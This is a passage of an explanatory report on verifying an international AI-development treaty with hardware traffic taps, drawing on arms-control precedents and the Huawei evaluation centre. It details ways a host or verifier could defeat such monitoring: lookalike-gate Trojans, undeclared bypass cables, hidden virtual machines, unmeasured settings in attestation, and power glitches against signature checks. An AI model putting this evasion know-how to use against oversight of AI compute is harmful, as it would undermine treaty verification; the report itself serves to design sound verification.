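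Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The few with identical or nearly identical dots were usually a gate and its opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. In the 65-nanometer library, some pairs came close to matching, but none matched perfectly. The 28-nanometer library was the worst, with five pairs that the comparison could not separate at all, so sharper pictures of the same features would not solve the problem. Images that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might separate some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect such images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to obtain.

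The researchers altered the layout of an Ibex processor, the core that OpenTitan uses, to show what an attacker could do with lookalike gates. Swapping two gates in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers worked with layout files and did not manufacture the altered chips, but the microscope images of the gates come from real chips. A mathematical proof about the Ibex design would not protect against this attack, because the design would still be correct even though the chip didn't match it.

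This Trojan is always on, so anyone who ran a program that tried to exceed its privileges would notice that the attempt succeeded. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more altered gates, as Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge, and each one would give an inspector another chance to spot the tampering. Testing and imaging therefore complement each other, because the smallest Trojans tend to be the easiest to find by testing.

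Designers can also avoid the problem by leaving the lookalike gates out of the chip. Software can identify these gates in advance, and omitting them has little effect on the chip's size or speed. For a tap, the two sides could require this in the specification and choose an older manufacturing technology with fewer lookalike pairs. A tap's own circuits may be simple enough for an older technology, though the parts that receive data from a fast link may not be.

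The remedy covers only attackers who replace one gate from the library with another. A malicious foundry could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which can alter a circuit without leaving an obvious mark in the images. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case and write that no practical defense is feasible against an essentially unrestricted attacker. This is a serious gap for a treaty, because the foundry might be in the host's or the verifier's country, and the government there could order it to cooperate in an attack.

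### Combining the methods

None of these methods checks everything. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) also found that no single technique gives enough protection for chips in general. They built a threat model, an account of who could attack a chip and how, that covers design through manufacturing and identifies the attacks with the greatest impact. They then evaluated existing countermeasures against it.

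They recommend using several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the products and stages of work where a successful attack would do the most damage. A tap's main chip would presumably get the strictest checks, since it has access to all of a server's traffic, while a part that only regulates power might need less. But someone would have to decide which parts are harmless, and an attacker would then look for a way in through those parts.

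Ilhan and colleagues also address the industry's secrecy. They suggest using neutral third parties to verify manufacturing and giving companies ways to share evidence without disclosing private data. They hope such arrangements could work across jurisdictions, even between geopolitical rivals. A neutral inspector could enter a foundry that would never admit a rival country's engineers. Such inspectors would be hard to find, because few countries have the necessary expertise and most of those have close ties to the United States or China.

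The US government has begun to set up its own tiers. On August 25, 2026, the National Security Agency and partner laboratories released a catalog of threats to custom chips and a guide to the first of three planned levels of assurance, according to the chip company Rambus. Both sides can check a tap against the catalog and add threats to it, though China is unlikely to accept the agency's judgment that a particular chip has not been compromised.

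Designers can also make a chip harder to alter. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, covers several methods. Functional filler cells fill a chip's empty spaces with working circuits, so that an attacker can't add a Trojan without removing circuits whose absence a test would detect. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and another adds wiring, and neither needs the whole design. Logic locking makes the chip useless without a secret key.

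Some of these techniques suit a treaty badly because they are usually meant to hide a design from the factory, while the parties to a treaty may want to publish theirs. The parties would also have to decide which side holds the key to a locked chip. Layout camouflaging, which the German study also covers, makes different gates look alike so that a chip is harder to copy, but it would also make a tap harder for inspectors to check.

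### How many taps to take apart

Because teardown destroys the chip, the parties can do it only to a sample. Suppose that a delivery contains N taps, that m of them are altered, and that inspectors choose n at random and take them apart. The number of ways to choose n taps from N is written C(N, n). Of these, C(N−m, n) contain no altered tap. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − C(N−m, n) / C(N, n).

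The table gives the results for 1,000 taps, each on a server with eight AI chips.

| Altered taps | AI chips affected | Chance with 50 teardowns | With 100 | With 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 80 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| 50 | 400 | 93% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 800 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To hide a large training run, the host has to blind many taps. Hiding a tenth of its 8,000 AI chips means altering 100 taps, and 50 teardowns would almost certainly find at least one of them. A host that altered only 10 taps would have a better than even chance of escaping detection in 50 teardowns, but it would hide only 80 chips, or 1 percent of the total.

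Teardowns protect the host much less. If the verifier has altered a single tap out of 1,000 so that it copies model weights, tearing down 50 gives only a 5 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the inspectors would have to destroy 950. To have 1,000 left after such an inspection, the parties would need to build 20,000 and destroy 19,000. A 5 percent risk might still deter a verifier that had a lot to lose from being caught, but a leading AI model could be worth that risk. The host therefore has to rely on inspections that can be done on every unit, and on limits on what any tap can send out.

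The table also understates how many taps the verifier must destroy, because it counts the destroyed taps among the 1,000. If the parties want 1,000 working taps and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 altered ones, they have to build about 1,350 and take apart about 350. Checking a larger delivery destroys a smaller share of it. If 1 percent of the taps are altered, taking apart about 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the delivery contains 100,000 taps or a million.

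All these figures assume that the inspectors recognize an altered tap whenever they take one apart. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one of 10 altered taps with 50 teardowns falls from 40 percent to about 22 percent. If the Trojan consists of gates that look identical to unaltered gates under the microscope, no number of scans will find it.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a Flashbots forum, suggests a way to measure how good the inspectors are. The organizers register every chip in a batch, alter some, and commit to a record of which ones before the inspection. Afterward they open the record and count how many the inspectors caught. With taps, the organizers would have to slip the altered units in among those already picked for teardown, so that none could end up in a data center.

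The sample has to be chosen at random, in a way neither side can steer. The forum post proposes using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. The two parties can also generate a random number themselves. Each picks a secret random number and gives the other its hash. Once both have the hashes, they reveal their numbers and add them together. The sum determines which serial numbers go to the laboratory. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The two parties need to record all the serial numbers before the draw and treat a refusal to reveal as a violation.

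An inspecting party that wanted to leave the agreement or embarrass its rival could also falsely claim to have found a Trojan in a chip it had just destroyed. The forum post discusses whether inspectors could stop the teardown halfway, so that the remains would support or refute the claim, but notes that a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to prove its identity. Having both sides present throughout the teardown would help, but if the chip came from a jointly supervised factory, finding that it had been altered would not show who had altered it.

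### Two identical sets

The United States and the Soviet Union worked out a related procedure for instruments that measured nuclear explosions. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until December 1990, because the two countries first had to agree on how to verify it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), ratification came about largely through the success of the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which each country's experts could assess how the other measured the yield of an explosion.

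One method in the treaty's 1990 protocol required the host to let the verifier, a rival state, put cables and sensors into a hole near the nuclear bomb and record the shock wave as it spread. Before using any type of equipment, the verifier had to give the host a sample with descriptions and electrical diagrams. The host had up to 45 days to examine every component and could reject any that threatened its secrets or safety.

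For an actual test, the verifier had to deliver two identical sets of the main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chose which set the verifier would use and added its own seals to that set's containers. The host could then open and inspect the other set for up to 30 days "without the presence of Designated Personnel", meaning the verifier's staff, but had to return it undamaged.

The arrangement gave each side what it most needed. The verifier had built both sets, and the host was never alone with the chosen one before the measurement. The host got a month alone with the other set, which could just as easily have been chosen. In MacArthur and colleagues' later proposal for warhead instruments, the inspectors make the choice.

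If a verifier doctors one of two sets, the host has only an even chance of choosing the other for use and opening the doctored one. If there are ten sets and the host uses one and inspects the other nine, the chance of inspecting the doctored set rises to 90 percent.

The protocol had a stricter rule for the cables and sensors. In front of the verifier's staff, the host mixed the items from both sets, divided them at random into two new sets, and chose one for use. Suppose each set had ten cables and the verifier had doctored all ten in one set. Without mixing, the host would miss them half the time. With mixing, it would miss them only if all ten landed in the set for use, a 1 in 184,756 chance. If the verifier had doctored just one cable, the host would still miss it half the time, even with mixing. The host could also cut as much as 150 meters of cable from the inspected set, and it could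 examine the chosen cables without damaging them to check that their construction was the same.

The verifier could save money by sending only one set of seismic instruments, but this gave it less assurance. The host had that set to itself for up to 30 days before delivering it for use, and the verifier's staff then had three days to certify in writing that it worked. With a month and a good laboratory, a host could have altered the instruments in many ways that such a check would not reveal.

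The host had another 30 days alone with the equipment after the measurement. The host could erase the memories, which the protocol expressly did not count as damage.

Taps would allow a more thorough version of this procedure. The host had to return everything except the cables intact, so it could not take the chips apart to check them against the diagrams. Taps would probably cost far less than the AI chips they monitor, so the parties could agree to destroy the ones they inspect. A data center also needs hundreds of taps at once, so the parties could mix a whole delivery, the way cables were mixed in the protocol, and each side could take a random sample to its own laboratory.

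The random choice would have been worthless if someone had swapped the chosen set on the way to the test site. The protocol therefore let the verifier's staff accompany the set from the point of entry and check their seals before anyone opened the containers.

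## Controlled installation

In a controlled installation, both sides follow a monitor from the place where they last checked it to the place where it will operate, then agree in writing on what they did. The closest treaty model comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Each could set up permanent monitoring equipment at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. In December 1989 they signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which covers how each could bring this equipment into the other's country and start using it.

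### From the crate to the rack

A tap would go through six steps: custody, unpacking, placement, a commissioning test, sealing and a signed record.

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the taps and when. Under the memorandum, the inspecting country sent an inventory at least ten days ahead, listing the contents of every container and where each major item would go. The host could examine the cargo at the point of entry, with the inspectors present, and both sides then sealed it. The inspectors could watch whenever the cargo changed vehicles. They could watch it inside a vehicle only if there was an unforeseen delay, so they relied on the seals for most of the journey.

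Custody protects whichever side isn't driving the truck. Without it, the earlier teardowns might be evidence about taps that never reached the racks.

At the plant, the two sides examined the seals together, and the inspectors opened each container in front of the host's escort. They compared the contents with the agreed list and drew up a joint inventory, which both sides had to sign before installation could start. For taps, the inventory would include serial numbers. Joint unpacking protects both sides because, if one side opened the crates alone and reported a strange component, the other could reply that the first had put it there, and they could never settle the argument.

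Technicians then fit each tap according to a wiring plan, a drawing of every server, network port and cable that marks where the taps go. The memorandum required the inspecting side to hand over and discuss its installation drawings before starting the work they described, and it allowed the host to watch that work. In a data center, the host's technicians would probably unplug the servers instead, while the inspectors watched. The plan protects the host against taps on links that the agreement doesn't cover. It also gives the verifier an agreed definition of full coverage, without which the host could call a missing tap a matter of interpretation.

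A commissioning test shows whether the tap works in its new position. The verifier picks random data on the spot, the host sends it through the server's link, and both sides compare the tap's report with the hashes they expect. If the tap samples 1 percent of the traffic and the test data travel in 1,000 pieces, it should record about ten. The chance that a working tap records none is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Sending different data to every server also catches mix-ups, such as tap 417 being installed on server 418's link. Without the test, the verifier could mistake a dead tap for one on a quiet link. A look-alike that works correctly during the test would still pass, so the test can't make up for a gap in custody.

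The host will want to run its own tests to check that the link still carries a full load and that the server stays connected if the tap loses power. The memorandum let the host observe testing. It also required the inspecting side to remove any equipment found capable of "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty", even after installation.

Finally, both sides seal the tap's case and connectors and sign a record of the date, serial numbers, positions, seal numbers and test results. The seals mainly protect the verifier. The record protects both sides, because without it either could claim at the next inspection that the tap had always looked that way.

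### What an intact seal proves

A seal records that somebody got in but, unlike a lock, is not meant to keep people out, as Johnston (2006) explains in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent years testing how well seals do this. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 seals without electronics, including some in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and the team defeated all of them quickly. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that the team had defeated all 94 seals it tested, some of them electronic. The Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries on those 94 seals. Price was a poor guide to security, though the earlier assessment also found that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the seals.

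These results are decades old, and specialists who can practice on spare seals have an advantage over a technician who has only one seal and one night to work on it. But a state could hire specialists and buy spare seals, and it would have months between inspections.

An ordinary seal has to store evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives an intruder time to remove that evidence. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposed "anti-evidence" seals. Such a seal holds a secret and erases it when opened, so to hide the tampering, the intruder has to recreate information that no longer exists.

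An enclosure can work in a similar way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions one that destroys an AI chip if it detects tampering. An enclosure around a separate tap would only have to erase the secret key the tap uses to sign its reports. After a false alarm, the parties would lose a tap rather than an AI chip.

If an inspector finds a tap's seal intact after a year, nobody has opened the case through the sealed opening since installation, provided that the seal is the original, it was too hard to defeat in the time available, and the inspector examined it properly. The cables also need seals, because a host could reroute the traffic without opening the case. With three seals per tap and two minutes per seal, checking all 1,000 taps would take 100 hours, and tired inspectors are more likely to miss signs of tampering.

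A broken seal doesn't prove cheating either, since staff can break one by accident. The memorandum sensibly required inspectors to keep at least two radiation detectors in sealed containers on the host's territory. If one still worked and nobody had tampered with its container, they used it. If somebody had tampered with all the containers, they used a fresh detector that the host had examined. That way, the inspection could go ahead before anyone decided who was to blame. A spare tap would likewise restore monitoring from that day on, though the records since the last check would remain in doubt.

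### One undeclared cable

If all six steps go perfectly for all 1,000 taps, the parties can say that each tap was correctly fitted in its place on the recorded date, but they cannot yet rule out anything bypassing the taps.

For example, the host might have connected spare ports on two servers with one cable that isn't on the wiring plan. Sixteen AI chips could then exchange data unseen, even though every tap's records are accurate and every hash matches. A verifier could probably tolerate this, since sixteen chips are only 0.2 percent of the host's 8,000. But the taps' records would look normal even with 500 such cables, as long as the host kept up the declared traffic. The power figures might reveal the missing computation.

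A single cable leading out of the building could matter more, because the host could use it to bring in a model trained elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a cable carrying 100 gigabytes a second could transfer in 20 seconds.

Inspectors have to examine the building as well as the taps to rule out a bypass. In a facility design check, engineers compare the building with its plans, preferably before the servers arrive, and identify every duct, tray and floor opening through which a cable could run. They also count the ports, because a bypass could be attached to any spare one. The parties could agree to remove the spare ports or to plug and seal them.

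Cable tracing means following each cable from end to end and comparing it with the plan. Inspectors can also unplug a tapped cable and see whether the server drops off the network. This test will find a forgotten second link, but probably not a deliberate one, because the host's software can keep that link silent during the visit. If there isn't time to trace everything, inspectors can choose servers at random. If 100 of the 1,000 servers had extra cables, checking all the cables at 50 servers would almost certainly find at least one. The same check would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a single extra cable that joins two servers.

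These odds assume that the cable is in place during the inspection. A host can unplug a cable in seconds and reconnect it the next day, which it can't do with a Trojan inside a chip. Evidence of full coverage therefore grows less reliable after the inspectors leave, unless monitoring continues. Cameras can cover the racks and cable trays, and seals can cover unused ports and cabinet doors. The cameras are monitors too, so they also need a controlled installation, and the host will want to help decide where they point.

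A different layout could make this easier. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between groups of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else, which is enough to answer users in text but not to take part efficiently in a larger training run. The host's 8,000 chips would form 63 groups, so inspectors could concentrate on 63 boundaries instead of 1,000 servers. They would still have to make sure that no fast cable crossed a boundary.

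### Votkinsk

American inspectors monitored a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, from 1988 to 2009. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked much alike in their canisters. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gate around the clock and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

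The two governments treated checking for other ways out as a separate job from installing equipment at the gate. The memorandum recorded that the gate at Votkinsk had one rail line and one road and that "there is no other exit". If the Soviets opened another, the Americans were to install equipment there too. Patrols checked that the fence was intact and that nothing had gone over or through it. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, added more equipment for this purpose. The US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed Soviet inspectors to attach sensor cables along a fence to signal where somebody had breached it. The American list included gate seals and motion-detecting cameras.

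It is much easier to check for missiles leaving a factory than for network cables in a data center. The inspectors at Votkinsk could let any railcar shorter than 14 meters through without inspection, whereas a network cable may be a few millimeters thick.

Installation was slow, even with both governments cooperating. Soviet engineers prepared the site, and the Americans installed traffic lights, cameras, computers and infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles. According to FAS, this took thousands of hours, and the equipment was in use by June 1989, almost a year after the first inspectors arrived. The most important instrument, CargoScan, was not yet in place. It was an X-ray machine that would scan a railcar and measure the second stage of the missile inside. Its images had a resolution of 7.2 millimeters, so the 20-centimeter difference between the two missiles spanned about 28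 pixels.

The memorandum allowed the machine to image only the second stage and a short margin at either end. The host attached radiation detectors to the railcar to check where the beam had gone, and if an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it in front of the host. If the machine broke down and the inspectors could not fix it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the host had caused the fault or the cause was beyond anyone's control.

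According to FAS, the last parts arrived in January 1990, and American experts tested the machine and declared it ready. Soviet officials disagreed, and in late February they raised concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the system.

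On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they had not accepted CargoScan as operational. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation. On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that it was leaving. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights, and had the canister opened so his inspectors could look at the missile. Two more railcars left that day after manual inspection but without a scan.

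Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the memorandum. According to FAS, CargoScan was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) called the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

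At Votkinsk, the parties had specified the machine down to the shape of its beam, yet they disagreed about who could declare it ready. An agreement on taps would need acceptance criteria before any equipment arrives, along with a rule for whether a server may run in the meantime. If the server may run without an accepted tap, the host gains by finding fault with the tap. If it must stay off, the verifier can idle the host's chips by withholding approval. The inspectors at Votkinsk could fall back on opening a canister and looking inside, but nobody can tell what a server is training by looking at it.

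The dispute also ended quickly because both governments wanted the treaty to work. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that success in resolving concerns under the INF Treaty, START and an earlier missile-defense treaty often depended more on political considerations than technical ones.

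Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START, with inspectors recording a unique identifier on each missile that left. The arrangement became one-sided after the United States stopped making the missile that Russia had the right to monitor, and Russia's right ended in April 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The United States wanted to extend its inspections in 2009, but Russia refused, and the last inspectors left on December 4, hours before START was due to expire, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The next treaty, New START, replaced the permanent monitoring post with a requirement to give notice within 48 hours when a missile or other treaty-limited item left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

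### Fitting taps in working data centers

Proposals for AI agreements rely heavily on physical access, partly because inspectors can be ready sooner than new hardware. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that countries could start inspecting data centers immediately, by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Most of the other mechanisms they examined needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor that technicians could add to existing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test it in under two years.

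*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty, would also start with human inspectors. They would have ongoing physical access to the chips while the parties develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that would reduce the number of inspections. The draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill only two of the servers in the running example and cost about $500,000 in 2025. With a threshold this low, inspectors would have to deal with many small owners as well as the giant data centers.

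Nvidia's 2023 shipments alone would need about 500,000 taps at one per eight-chip server. If fitting each tap takes an hour and two inspectors watch, the job would take a million inspector-hours, or roughly 600 inspectors working for a year. One tap per chip would take about 4,700 inspectors. By comparison, the US agency that carried out INF inspections prepared for its first year with 300 government employees and a budget of $82.9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. The number of AI chips has grown a great deal since 2023.

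An hour of downtime per server is only about 0.01 percent of a year, but the timing matters more to the host, because a training run can use thousands of servers at once and unplugging one may interrupt them all. The host would probably insist on fitting taps between runs or during scheduled maintenance, and a verifier in a hurry might see this as stalling.

Taps would be easier to install in new data centers. The company that assembles the racks could fit the taps before shipping, so inspectors could watch a few assembly plants instead of every data center. The chain of custody would then have to cover entire racks, and each site would still need a commissioning test and a cable check. Scher and colleagues also want to consolidate existing chips into monitored facilities. The parties could fit taps during the move, while the servers were off, and could choose buildings with few places to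 hide a cable.

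## Jointly approved software and updates

Most practical taps will run some software, since changing a fixed circuit means replacing the tap. After the taps are installed and sealed, both sides will want to update that software to fix bugs and security flaws and to keep up with changes in how developers' AI chips communicate. Each side has to be sure that the other can't use an update to undo what the reviews, teardowns and seals established, so the taps should accept only programs that both sides have approved.

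### One update, step by step

Suppose the taps run version 7 of their program, and the verifier's engineers notice that it never samples very long messages. They correct the source code, the text that programmers write, and send it to the host. Engineers on both sides review the changes and ask why each was made. Once satisfied, they compare hashes to confirm that they have read the same text.

A tap can't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first has to translate it into machine instructions, and the result is very hard for a person to read. Each side therefore compiles the source on its own computers. With a reproducible build, both get the identical program, down to the last bit, so comparing hashes exposes any extra instructions that one side has slipped in. (If both sides use the same doctored compiler, the hashes will match anyway, so the compiler needs a review too.)

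Most software does not build reproducibly by default. For instance, a compiler may insert the date or a folder name into the program. To get identical results, the parties have to fix every input, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts, and identify each one by its hash. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers often settle for having a trusted service such as GitHub build the program and vouch for it. That would work poorly for a treaty because an American company owns GitHub.

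Both sides then sign the program. Each signer creates a digital signature by using a private key to compute a number from the program's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. Every tap holds both sides' public keys and installs a program only if both signatures are valid. This is a simple case of threshold signing, in which a device requires signatures from at least k of n authorized keys. Here, k and n are both 2.

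The taps also need rollback protection, because signatures alone would not stop the host from reinstalling an older version that both sides signed, such as version 7. Each tap uses a counter that can only increase to record the newest version it has accepted, and it rejects anything older. Both sides' signatures must cover the version number as well as the software, or the host could relabel version 7 as version 9.

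Finally, the tap attests to what it loaded. The verifier sends it a new random number, and the tap returns a signed statement containing that number and the hash of its program. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old statement. The parties would probably update ten taps first and wait a few days, because a bug in version 8 could otherwise disable all 1,000. In the meantime, the verifier can tell from the attestations which taps still have the old flaw.

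### What the signatures rest on

If a tap attests that it is running version 8, the verifier wants to conclude that the tap is running software both sides reviewed. That conclusion depends on four premises.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Both sides reviewed the same source code | Matching hashes of the source |
| The program came from that source | Matching hashes from two independent builds |
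| The tap loads only what both sides signed | The tap's hardware |
| The tap reports truthfully what it loaded | The tap's hardware |

Each side can check the source code and the program at home, on computers it trusts. But these checks cannot show what a tap in the host's building loads or reports.

The tap must check the signatures on any replaceable software before running it, usually with a small program that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip. If a hidden circuit makes this check succeed every time, the signatures provide no protection. The hardware also stores the public keys and the version number. A host that could replace the verifier's public key with one of its own could sign for both sides.

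Even a genuine chip can fail under attack. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can replace a device's program and then disturb its power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the program's signature. An unprotected chip may then accept the signature by mistake. Designers can make this attack harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results. The host controls the power to every tap, so this is one of the first attacks the parties' hostile testers should try.

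Sharing source code also gives less assurance than it seems to, because two teams can read the same code and both miss an important flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They recommend that designers justify every choice in detail to their foreign partners, since a choice with a hidden purpose is harder to justify over the alternatives. This is easier to do for an update than for a whole program because an update changes less. But several updates that look harmless individually could do damage together, so the reviewers should occasionally reread the entire program.

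### The Huawei center

Matching a program to its source can be difficult. Britain spent about a decade trying to do it for equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. British phone and broadband networks used a lot of this equipment, so Britain was in a similar position to a host with a rival's devices in its buildings.

In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined the company's products and source code for flaws. Huawei owned and funded the center, but the staff needed the same British security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014, an oversight board reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. A senior British cybersecurity official led the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

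The source code review was useful only if the networks ran the same code. The center first tried to confirm this in 2011, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. It couldn't, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that a small change in a product's version number did not always mean a small change in its code. That December, Huawei promised to provide all the code and the means to build it.

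In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board concluded that the center had fulfilled its obligations. But it also described the incomplete code and Huawei's failure to build the same program twice, both of which limited the assurance the board could give.

By the 2018 report, Huawei had redelivered the code, and every new package contained more than the old one. Engineers had chosen four products for a trial and had repeatedly built Huawei's distributed version of one of them from source. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected all the products to be done by mid-2020. Until then, it offered "only limited assurance" because nobody could trace the reviewed source to the programs in use.

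A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that no British operator had been able to install the one product that matched, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have. The center had not finished checking the other three. It had found that matching was so difficult because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its compilers could give different results from the same source, and components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents. The center had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings. British officials now decided that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, and the board said it could give only limited assurance until that happened.

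The center had matched eight builds by the 2020 report. The board still gave only limited assurance, partly because Huawei had achieved the matches through a special project for Britain, and officials doubted that it would continue to achieve them. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* counted eight builds for 2020 and called the progress "in line with expectations", but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

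A match is no evidence of quality, as the board had warned in 2019. Its report that year described mobile base station software that apparently contained ten publicly known flaws from a common encryption library, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it called the unsafe version. A reviewer who trusted the name would have missed the problem. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible.

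Taps should be much easier to match. Their program would be tiny compared with Huawei's, and the parties could require reproducible builds from version 1 instead of adding them to an old build process. All the taps could also run one version, whereas in 2019 the center had to analyze five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. But Huawei wanted to keep its British customers, and a party to a treaty may have less reason to cooperate.

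Trade restrictions by a third country, the United States, also disrupted the center's work. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist that also covered the center, which made it harder for the center to buy testing equipment. After the United States tightened its rules in 2020, British officials advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because the officials might no longer be able to give enough assurance about them.

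Huawei's equipment kept running in British networks throughout the years when the board could give only limited assurance. The parties to a treaty would have to decide in advance what happens to a server when one of them no longer trusts the tap on it.

### Who holds the keys

Each side has to guard its signing key for as long as the taps are in use. If the host stole the verifier's key, it could approve any program it liked. If the verifier lost its key, nobody could update the taps again. Each side can reduce both risks by dividing its authority among three officials and requiring any two of them to sign. Petrie and Aarne also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge.

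The tap needs its own private key to sign attestations. For today's commercial chips, the manufacturer (AMD, Intel or NVIDIA) puts a secret key into each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine product. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip.

If the host could persuade or order the manufacturer to certify a false key, it could send the verifier flawless-looking reports from taps that don't exist, without tampering with any real ones.

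The parties could certify the taps' keys themselves, without the manufacturer. Each tap could generate its own key during installation, in front of both sides, and they could enter the public key in the signed installation record. The verifier would then accept attestations only from those 1,000 keys. This would stop the manufacturer from certifying extra taps, but not from building a chip whose supposedly random keys it can predict. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny irregularities in the individual chip, as a way to tie the key to the hardware. Both methods still depend on the chip being the one the parties reviewed.

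### What an honest attestation leaves out

Even with a genuine tap and a secure key, an attestation covers only what the chip measured. Many chips measure their software in stages as they start. Before each stage runs, the chip hashes it and combines the result with a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads later can't erase the record of what came before. But anything the chip doesn't hash is missing from the record.

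The part that the hash doesn't cover is often a setting. Suppose the tap's program reads its sampling rate from a separate file, and the host changes the rate from 1 percent to 0.001 percent. The tap now records almost nothing, but the program's hash is unchanged and the attestation is still correct.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's private processing, which runs AI features on users' messages inside protected machines. According to Gloria Z, the company heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Settings that turn features on or off, environment variables and startup options must all be measured if they affect what the program does. Otherwise an attacker can defeat the check without breaking the hash function. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

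For taps, the parties could forbid settings from outside the program and build every value into it. Changing the sampling rate would then require a full update with two signatures. That would be slower, but the host would have no settings to adjust.

An attestation also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If the host breaks into the running program a week later, the old measurement is still correct but doesn't reveal the break-in. Restarting the taps at random times would remove changes that exist only in working memory, but not the flaw that let the host in.

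Activity elsewhere on the machine is harder to deal with. A large server can run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the same hardware. One can accurately attest that it runs an approved AI model with all the agreed safeguards while the operator runs something else in another. Because the virtual machines are isolated from each other, the first one's attestation doesn't reveal what the second is running.

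Gloria Z calculates that in a data center with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1 percent would amount to 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, the operator would need about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

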